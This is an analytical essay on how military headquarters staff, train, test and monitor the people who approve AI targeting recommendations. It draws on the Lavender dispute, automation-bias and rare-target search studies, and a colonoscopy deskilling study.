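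Suppose the software makes 100 wrong recommendations and a single approver lets 40 through. If a second approver's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, only 16 would get past both. But if 30 of the errors can't be detected from the file, perhaps because everything in it comes from the same old record, both approvers will miss all 30. Suppose each also misses 10 of the other 70, but rarely the same ones. About 31 errors then get past both, so the second approver catches nine of the 40 errors the first one missed, instead of 24.

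Requiring two approvers to agree also blocks more good recommendations. If each independently rejects 5 percent of them, together they reject almost 10 percent. People may also check less carefully when they know somebody else will look. If each approver missed 20 of the 70 visible errors instead of 10, about 36 errors would get through, hardly fewer than with one careful approver.

The experiments give little reason to expect more from a second approver. A second crew member didn't reduce errors in Skitka's simulated cockpit. In the face-matching study by Kokje and colleagues, people sometimes made the same mistake as the AI before they had seen its answer, so a second approver who couldn't see the recommendation wouldn't be persuaded by it but could still misread the evidence in the same way. No one can catch the 30 invisible errors without new information, but a second approver who has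 to obtain a recent image or consult a source that the software didn't use would have a chance.

An authority can test whether a second approver helps before it doubles the staff. It would give the same cases to single approvers, to pairs who see the same screen, and to pairs in which the second person works without the recommendation but with one additional source. For each arrangement, it would record the wrong recommendations approved, the good ones rejected and the staff time used. If pairs sharing a screen do little better than one person, the second approver's time would be better spent getting newer images.

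## Workload, skill loss and checks once approvers are on duty

A licence shows that someone can catch wrong recommendations when there is time to examine them. On duty, that time depends on how many files arrive and how many people are on shift.

### How many approvers a headquarters needs

Suppose 300 recommendations arrive each day and a proper check takes 12 minutes. That adds up to 60 hours of checking a day, enough to fill 2.5 round-the-clock posts if nobody ever paused. If approvers spend 70 percent of each shift on files and the rest on handovers, phone calls and breaks, the headquarters needs about 3.6 posts, or four in practice. European aviation rules normally require airport screeners to rest from X-ray images for at least ten minutes after every 20, which limits them to 67 percent, slightly less than the share assumed here.

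In general, the number of posts needed is *nt* / (1,440*u*), where *n* is the number of recommendations a day, *t* is the minutes each check takes, *u* is the share of the shift that people spend checking, and 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day.

Staffing four posts around the clock takes 672 hours a week, or 16 people working 42 hours each, before allowing for leave or illness.

| Posts filled round the clock | Minutes available for each of 300 files | Files checked if each gets 12 minutes |
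|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 84 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 168 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 252 |
| 4 | 13.4 | All 300 |

With one post, the approver might have time to open the original image and find its date, but would have no time to look for recent signs of civilians, trace the record to its source or question an analyst. The approver could instead give 84 files the full 12 minutes and leave 216 waiting, but another 216 would join them the next day. The headquarters should choose between these options before the queue forms, because an approver who has to choose at three in the morning, with higher command on the phone, will probably shorten the checks.

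Daily averages also understate how many approvers the headquarters needs at busy times. If 100 of the 300 files arrive within four hours and none can wait, it needs about seven approvers for those hours.

Spending less time on easy files helps. Half the files could get 4 minutes each and the other half 20, for the same 60 hours. But somebody has to sort the files first, using records that may be wrong. If officials have described the Minab strike correctly, the school would have looked like an easy case, because the database listed it as a military site.

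### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that flagged suspected militants in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects in the first weeks of the war. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

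The officer handled dozens of targets a day, according to the fuller quotation in Common Dreams. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take 17 minutes, so a shortage of time doesn't explain the haste unless other duties filled the shift. Abraham's sources said officers rushed because the army didn't require them to examine the intelligence behind Lavender's choices. If that is right, more staff would not have helped much unless the army also changed its orders.

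The army rejected the account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently (quoted in The Conversation). But *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

Later reporting suggests that 20 seconds poorly describes the whole system. Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, reprinted in the NZ Herald, found that about 300 soldiers worked round the clock in the early days and that vetting a recommendation took between three minutes and five hours. But the investigation also supports part of Abraham's account. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and cut this to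 one when the war began. A soldier said some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male.

The argument resumed in September 2026 over *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham directed with Rachel Szor. A military official quoted in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) described seven stages of targeting. The official, who had not seen the whole film, said its witnesses had worked only in the first stage, intelligence analysis. In the later stages, the official said, another intelligence officer verifies the material, planners choose a weapon, lawyers review the plan, a commander decides, staff check new information just before the strike, and a separate unit reviews the result.

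The army said in a statement that AI had never independently selected targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

That objection has some merit, because an analyst may not know what a lawyer or commander did with the file afterwards. But the later stages protect a wrongly identified person only if somebody checks again who the person is. A lawyer who weighs expected civilian deaths against the value of killing a militant may assume that the target is a militant.

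Elliott thinks both sides could be largely truthful, with the army describing its procedures and the sources describing what people did under pressure. To estimate the workload, he took the 3,600 targets the air force announced in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guessed that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at once. He found it implausible that they could review targets diligently at that pace. His figures don't quite prove this, since they leave about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time per target, or 12 if lawyers work 70 percent of the time. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that not every file needs a lawyer and criticised the article's reliance on unnamed sources.

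The army almost certainly used Lavender widely, which a writer for the London Review of Books confirmed with separate sources. Officers probably approved some targets very quickly in the first weeks, since sources for two separate investigations described almost the same minimal check. Nobody outside the army knows how many targets they approved this quickly. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Logs showing when each officer opened a file and what they looked at would settle much of the dispute.

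### The case that training can't rescue a badly arranged job

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, a human signature "tells us remarkably little about who is being killed". On this view, training the officers better would change little, because the arrangement exists to keep the strikes going.

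The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a more general argument in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. Designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't automate. The operator has to watch a machine that rarely fails, a task people do badly, and gets little practice at the work the machine has taken over. When the machine fails, the operator has to step in, often in an unusual situation that demands more skill than the old job did. Operators of highly automated systems therefore need more training than their predecessors, although buyers often hope to save money on training.

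Bainbridge also saw a problem that training can't remove. If an organisation uses a computer because it can weigh more information faster than a person, the person can't check its decisions by doing the same work at the same speed. They can only judge whether the answer looks reasonable. An approver with 20 seconds can check little more than whether a target is on land and inside the war zone.

A human operator who controlled very little can take the blame that would otherwise fall on the people who designed and ordered the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an operator a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. Training might make this worse, since a course certificate would show that the operator knew how the software fails.

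Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of those algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed software. He proposes that agencies show their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. None of this research concerned air strikes, but his proposal would suit them well.

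Some critics want the law to guarantee approvers time to decide. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a drone has turned towards a friendly convoy, but it is too short to review a target file. A minimum that low could also easily become the usual time allowed.

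Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that having a human supervise a machine gives a false sense of security. Her example is Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because correcting the computer makes a crash more likely. But she is more hopeful, because armed forces have unusual control over how their people use technology, through testing, doctrine and training. Her example may make relying on a machine look safer than it is in targeting. The Navy knows from a great many launches when the computer flies better than the pilot, and few headquarters know as much about their targeting software.

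### Why staffing, authority and training depend on one another

The reply to the critics is that training was never supposed to work alone. Suppose an approver can stop a wrong recommendation only if they have time for a full check, they spot the error and their refusal is upheld. Suppose also that approvers who do a full check spot half the errors before a course and 80 percent afterwards, and that nine in ten refusals are upheld.

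| | Errors stopped before the course | Errors stopped after the course |
|---|---|---|
| One post, full checks on 28 percent of files | 13% | 20% |
| Four posts, full checks on every file | 45% | 72% |

The same course stops about 8 more errors in every 100 at the short-staffed, one-post headquarters and 27 more at the other. The first row slightly understates how many errors are caught, because a hurried approver will still catch some obvious mistakes. The critics are therefore right to start with hiring, which does far more than training at the one-post headquarters. But even with enough people, more than half the errors get through until the approvers learn to spot them.

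Approvers' authority to refuse matters just as much. If superiors reversed half of all refusals instead of a tenth, the best figure in the table would fall from 72 percent to 40. The Post's sources described a related weakness in Israeli intelligence, where it became harder for junior analysts to take warnings straight to senior commanders as the organisation came to value technology more. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

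An approver should be able to refuse a file, send it back for more information, or stop the queue when it holds more files than the shift can check. Anyone who overrules the approver should have to sign for the decision and give a reason. If the queue stops, some lawful targets will escape and people may die as a result, so a commander who has seen the figures should decide whether to accept shorter checks.

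Extra staff can't give a missile battery's crew more time during an attack, so the crew has to make most of its judgements beforehand, when it decides which mode to use and which parts of the sky to leave out of automatic engagement.

### Losing the skill that the software replaces

Deskilling means losing a skill because a machine has taken over the practice that maintained it. The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published it in 2025 in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

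At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on colonoscopy video. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent). The six-point fall had a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points and remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

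These were experienced people and their skill declined quickly, which is worrying for approvers. When a link fails or testers find a fault, a headquarters switches off the AI's recommendations and relies on skills its approvers may have stopped practising.

But the study can't show that lost skill was the cause. The patients before and after were different people, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the clinics also became much busier. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skill was unchanged. Three months also seems a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations.

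The study also found that, with the AI's help, the doctors detected adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which was still fewer than before they started using it. Since trials have generally found that such software helps doctors find more, the later patients or working conditions may have been different. The study is a good reason to regularly measure how well approvers perform without AI, but it is weak evidence of how fast they will lose that skill.

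New approvers, by contrast, may never learn to find a truck themselves if a yellow box has always marked it for them.

One safe way to keep up practice is to hide the software's recommendation on a few real files until the approver has written down a judgement from the evidence. If this is done for 15 of 300 files a day, it gives three hours of unaided practice without adding work, since each file needs a check anyway. The approver then sees the recommendation and resolves any disagreement before deciding. A supervisor who keeps the first judgements can see whether they get worse over the months.

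### Why people miss rare errors

The fewer errors software makes, the harder each one is for an approver to catch, because people are worse at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 study in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

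At those rates, an approver who sees 300 recommendations a day, three of them wrong, would miss about one error a day. If rarity made no difference, the approver would miss about one every five days. Target files differ from pictures of suitcases, so the exact numbers won't carry over, but the effect also appears among professionals doing their normal work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a clinic's routine over nine months, so that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers, compared with 12 percent when they saw the same cases as a set.

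People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they report something, which is known in signal detection theory as a change of criterion. Sometimes they press the usual button too fast. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the extra misses largely disappeared in their task when people could correct their last answer, though Wolfe's group later found that they persisted in other kinds of search. A headquarters could easily allow for such slips by holding each approval for a minute so that the approver can withdraw it.

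Airports tackle the problem with threat image projection. Software in the X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine displays a message that it was a test, and the screener looks again at the real bag. If the screener misses it, the machine displays a message about the miss. This makes threats seem less rare, gives screeners immediate feedback, and gives supervisors a record of how often each screener spots the fake threats. The fake images have to be realistic and change often, or screeners will learn to recognise the fakes instead of the threats.

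### Keeping hidden tests away from live weapons

Inserting imaginary targets into a working targeting system, as baggage screening does with imaginary guns, could kill people. A screener who misses an imaginary gun lets through a harmless bag, but if an approver fails to catch an imaginary command post, its coordinates may go to an aircraft.

Even a test file that the approver rejects could survive as a copy in another headquarters' spreadsheet. Approvers might also start to mistake real warnings for tests. Someone who sees ambulances outside a supposed barracks could reject the file as a test and never report that the database is wrong. Altering a real file would be worst. If an examiner hid the mark that shows civilians in a building and the approver missed the change, a strike could kill them.

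Test files should therefore never enter the live queue. The approver hands the live desk to a colleague and works for a while on a separate copy of the system. Some rules would make this safer:

- The copy has no connection to weapons, live target lists or the network that carries orders.
- Examiners build test files from closed cases or invented places and never edit a current record.
- Every test file carries a hidden marker, and the live system refuses any file that has it. Somebody tries this out before each session.
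- Nobody can export or print from the copy, and technicians wipe it afterwards.
- One named officer knows about every test and can end the session at once if the headquarters needs the approver back.
- Battery crews never take such tests on a console that controls loaded launchers.

This loses the surprise that makes the airport version so realistic, since approvers will know they are being tested, though not which files are wrong. It may still keep much of the benefit. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding rare targets after the feedback had stopped. An approver could start each shift with ten minutes of labelled images, half of them wrong.

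The bursts work mainly by making people more willing to report a target. For approvers, that means being more willing to suspect the software, so they may also reject more good recommendations. The supervisor should watch for this and use fewer wrong images if it happens.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

Between tests, a supervisor can look for signs that approvers have stopped checking. The supervisor can find all five signs below in the system's ordinary logs and the records of later reviews, but none is reliable alone.

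| Sign | What might worry a supervisor | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Almost every file goes through | Earlier reviewers may already have removed the bad ones |
| Time per case | Approvals take seconds | Clear cases are quick, and a file left open over lunch looks like careful work |
| Sources opened | The approver reads only the summary | People can open an image without studying it, or look at it on a colleague's screen |
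| Overrides | The approver never rejects a recommendation | The software may have been right, and a quota would produce arbitrary refusals |
| Overrides later shown right | Few of the refusals were justified | Nobody may ever learn the truth about a target that the force didn't strike |

The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose the software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and analysts discard 8 of the wrong ones. The commander then receives 92 files, of which 90 are right. A perfect commander would approve about 98 percent of them, and a commander who approved everything would have a rate of 100 percent.

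The shortest times per case are more informative than the average. If it takes 40 seconds to load the original image and read its date, a supervisor can count the approvals that took less than 40 seconds. If that count rises only on one approver's shifts, the supervisor should talk to that approver. If it rises on everyone's shifts, there are probably too many cases for the staff, and disciplining people would be unfair and useless.

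Scoring approvers by the share of their overrides that later prove correct can reward those who are reluctant to override. Suppose two approvers review the same month of recommendations, 30 of which are wrong. The first overrides 10 and is right about 9 of them, or 90 percent. The second overrides 40 and is right about 24, or 60 percent. The first scores higher but lets 21 errors through, compared with 6 for the second. The second also blocks 16 good recommendations, so which approver did better depends on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed target.

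A supervisor can't make this comparison without knowing how many errors there were. Overrides reveal only the errors that somebody caught, so a reviewer also has to recheck a random sample of approvals, if possible before the strike and without knowing who approved them. Rechecking 15 approvals a day at 12 minutes each takes three hours a day and covers 300 cases in 20 days. If 2 percent of approvals are wrong, the reviewer would find about six errors. That is too few to rank the approvers, but enough to disprove a headquarters' belief that it made no mistakes.

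### Review after strikes

After a strike, reviewers should first judge the file as it stood at the time of approval, without knowing the result, as in an examination. They can then compare what the approver expected with what happened.

Which strikes are reviewed matters as much as how they are reviewed. The Israeli army says its assessments of unintended harm to civilians have led it to review hundreds of incidents. By its own count it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, so even 900 reviews would equal only 6 percent of that number. Reviews that start only when someone suspects harm will miss mistakes that nobody witnessed or reported. Also reviewing a random sample of apparently successful strikes would catch some of them.

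Outside investigators sometimes uncover information that the armed forces do not publish. Marijan cites an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars into the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American strike in Iraq in 2024. He is the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials acknowledged using AI for targeting. Marijan wants commanders, operators and lawyers to document their decisions well enough for independent reviewers to trace them.

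Approvers should hear their review results while they still remember the case, including when they got it right. When a reviewer finds an error that other approvers could repeat, such as relying on a database that still lists a clinic at its old address, the whole shift needs to know that day.

### Fatigue limits and software updates

Tiredness undoes training, and training records don't show it. In a 1997 experiment by Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid, people who had been awake for 17 hours did about as badly on a hand-eye coordination task as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in many countries. An approver's task is different, but judgement probably doesn't hold up much better.

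US rules limit nuclear reactor operators to 16 hours of work in any 24 and 72 in any seven days, with at least ten hours off between shifts. Those are outer limits for people who spend much of a shift watching a stable plant. For approvers with a constant queue, 12 hours seems a more sensible maximum, with another person taking over the files every hour or two. Armies at war will break such limits. When they do, they should log it and give the hardest files to whoever slept most recently, because tired people are poor judges of how tired they are.

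Before their first shift with a new software version, approvers need whatever practice or retest the licensing rules require for that kind of change. Supervisors also have to start their charts again, because a fall in overrides after an update could mean that the software has improved or that approvers trust it more.

For the first few days, the headquarters can recheck more of the approvals. Rechecking 300 would take 60 hours of work, as much as a full day's normal checking, so commanders will be tempted to skip it in the middle of a campaign.

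If retraining or expired licences take two of the 16 approvers off the roster, the other 14 each have to work 48 hours a week to fill the same four posts. Without a reserve of approvers, the headquarters will either postpone the retraining or shorten the checks.
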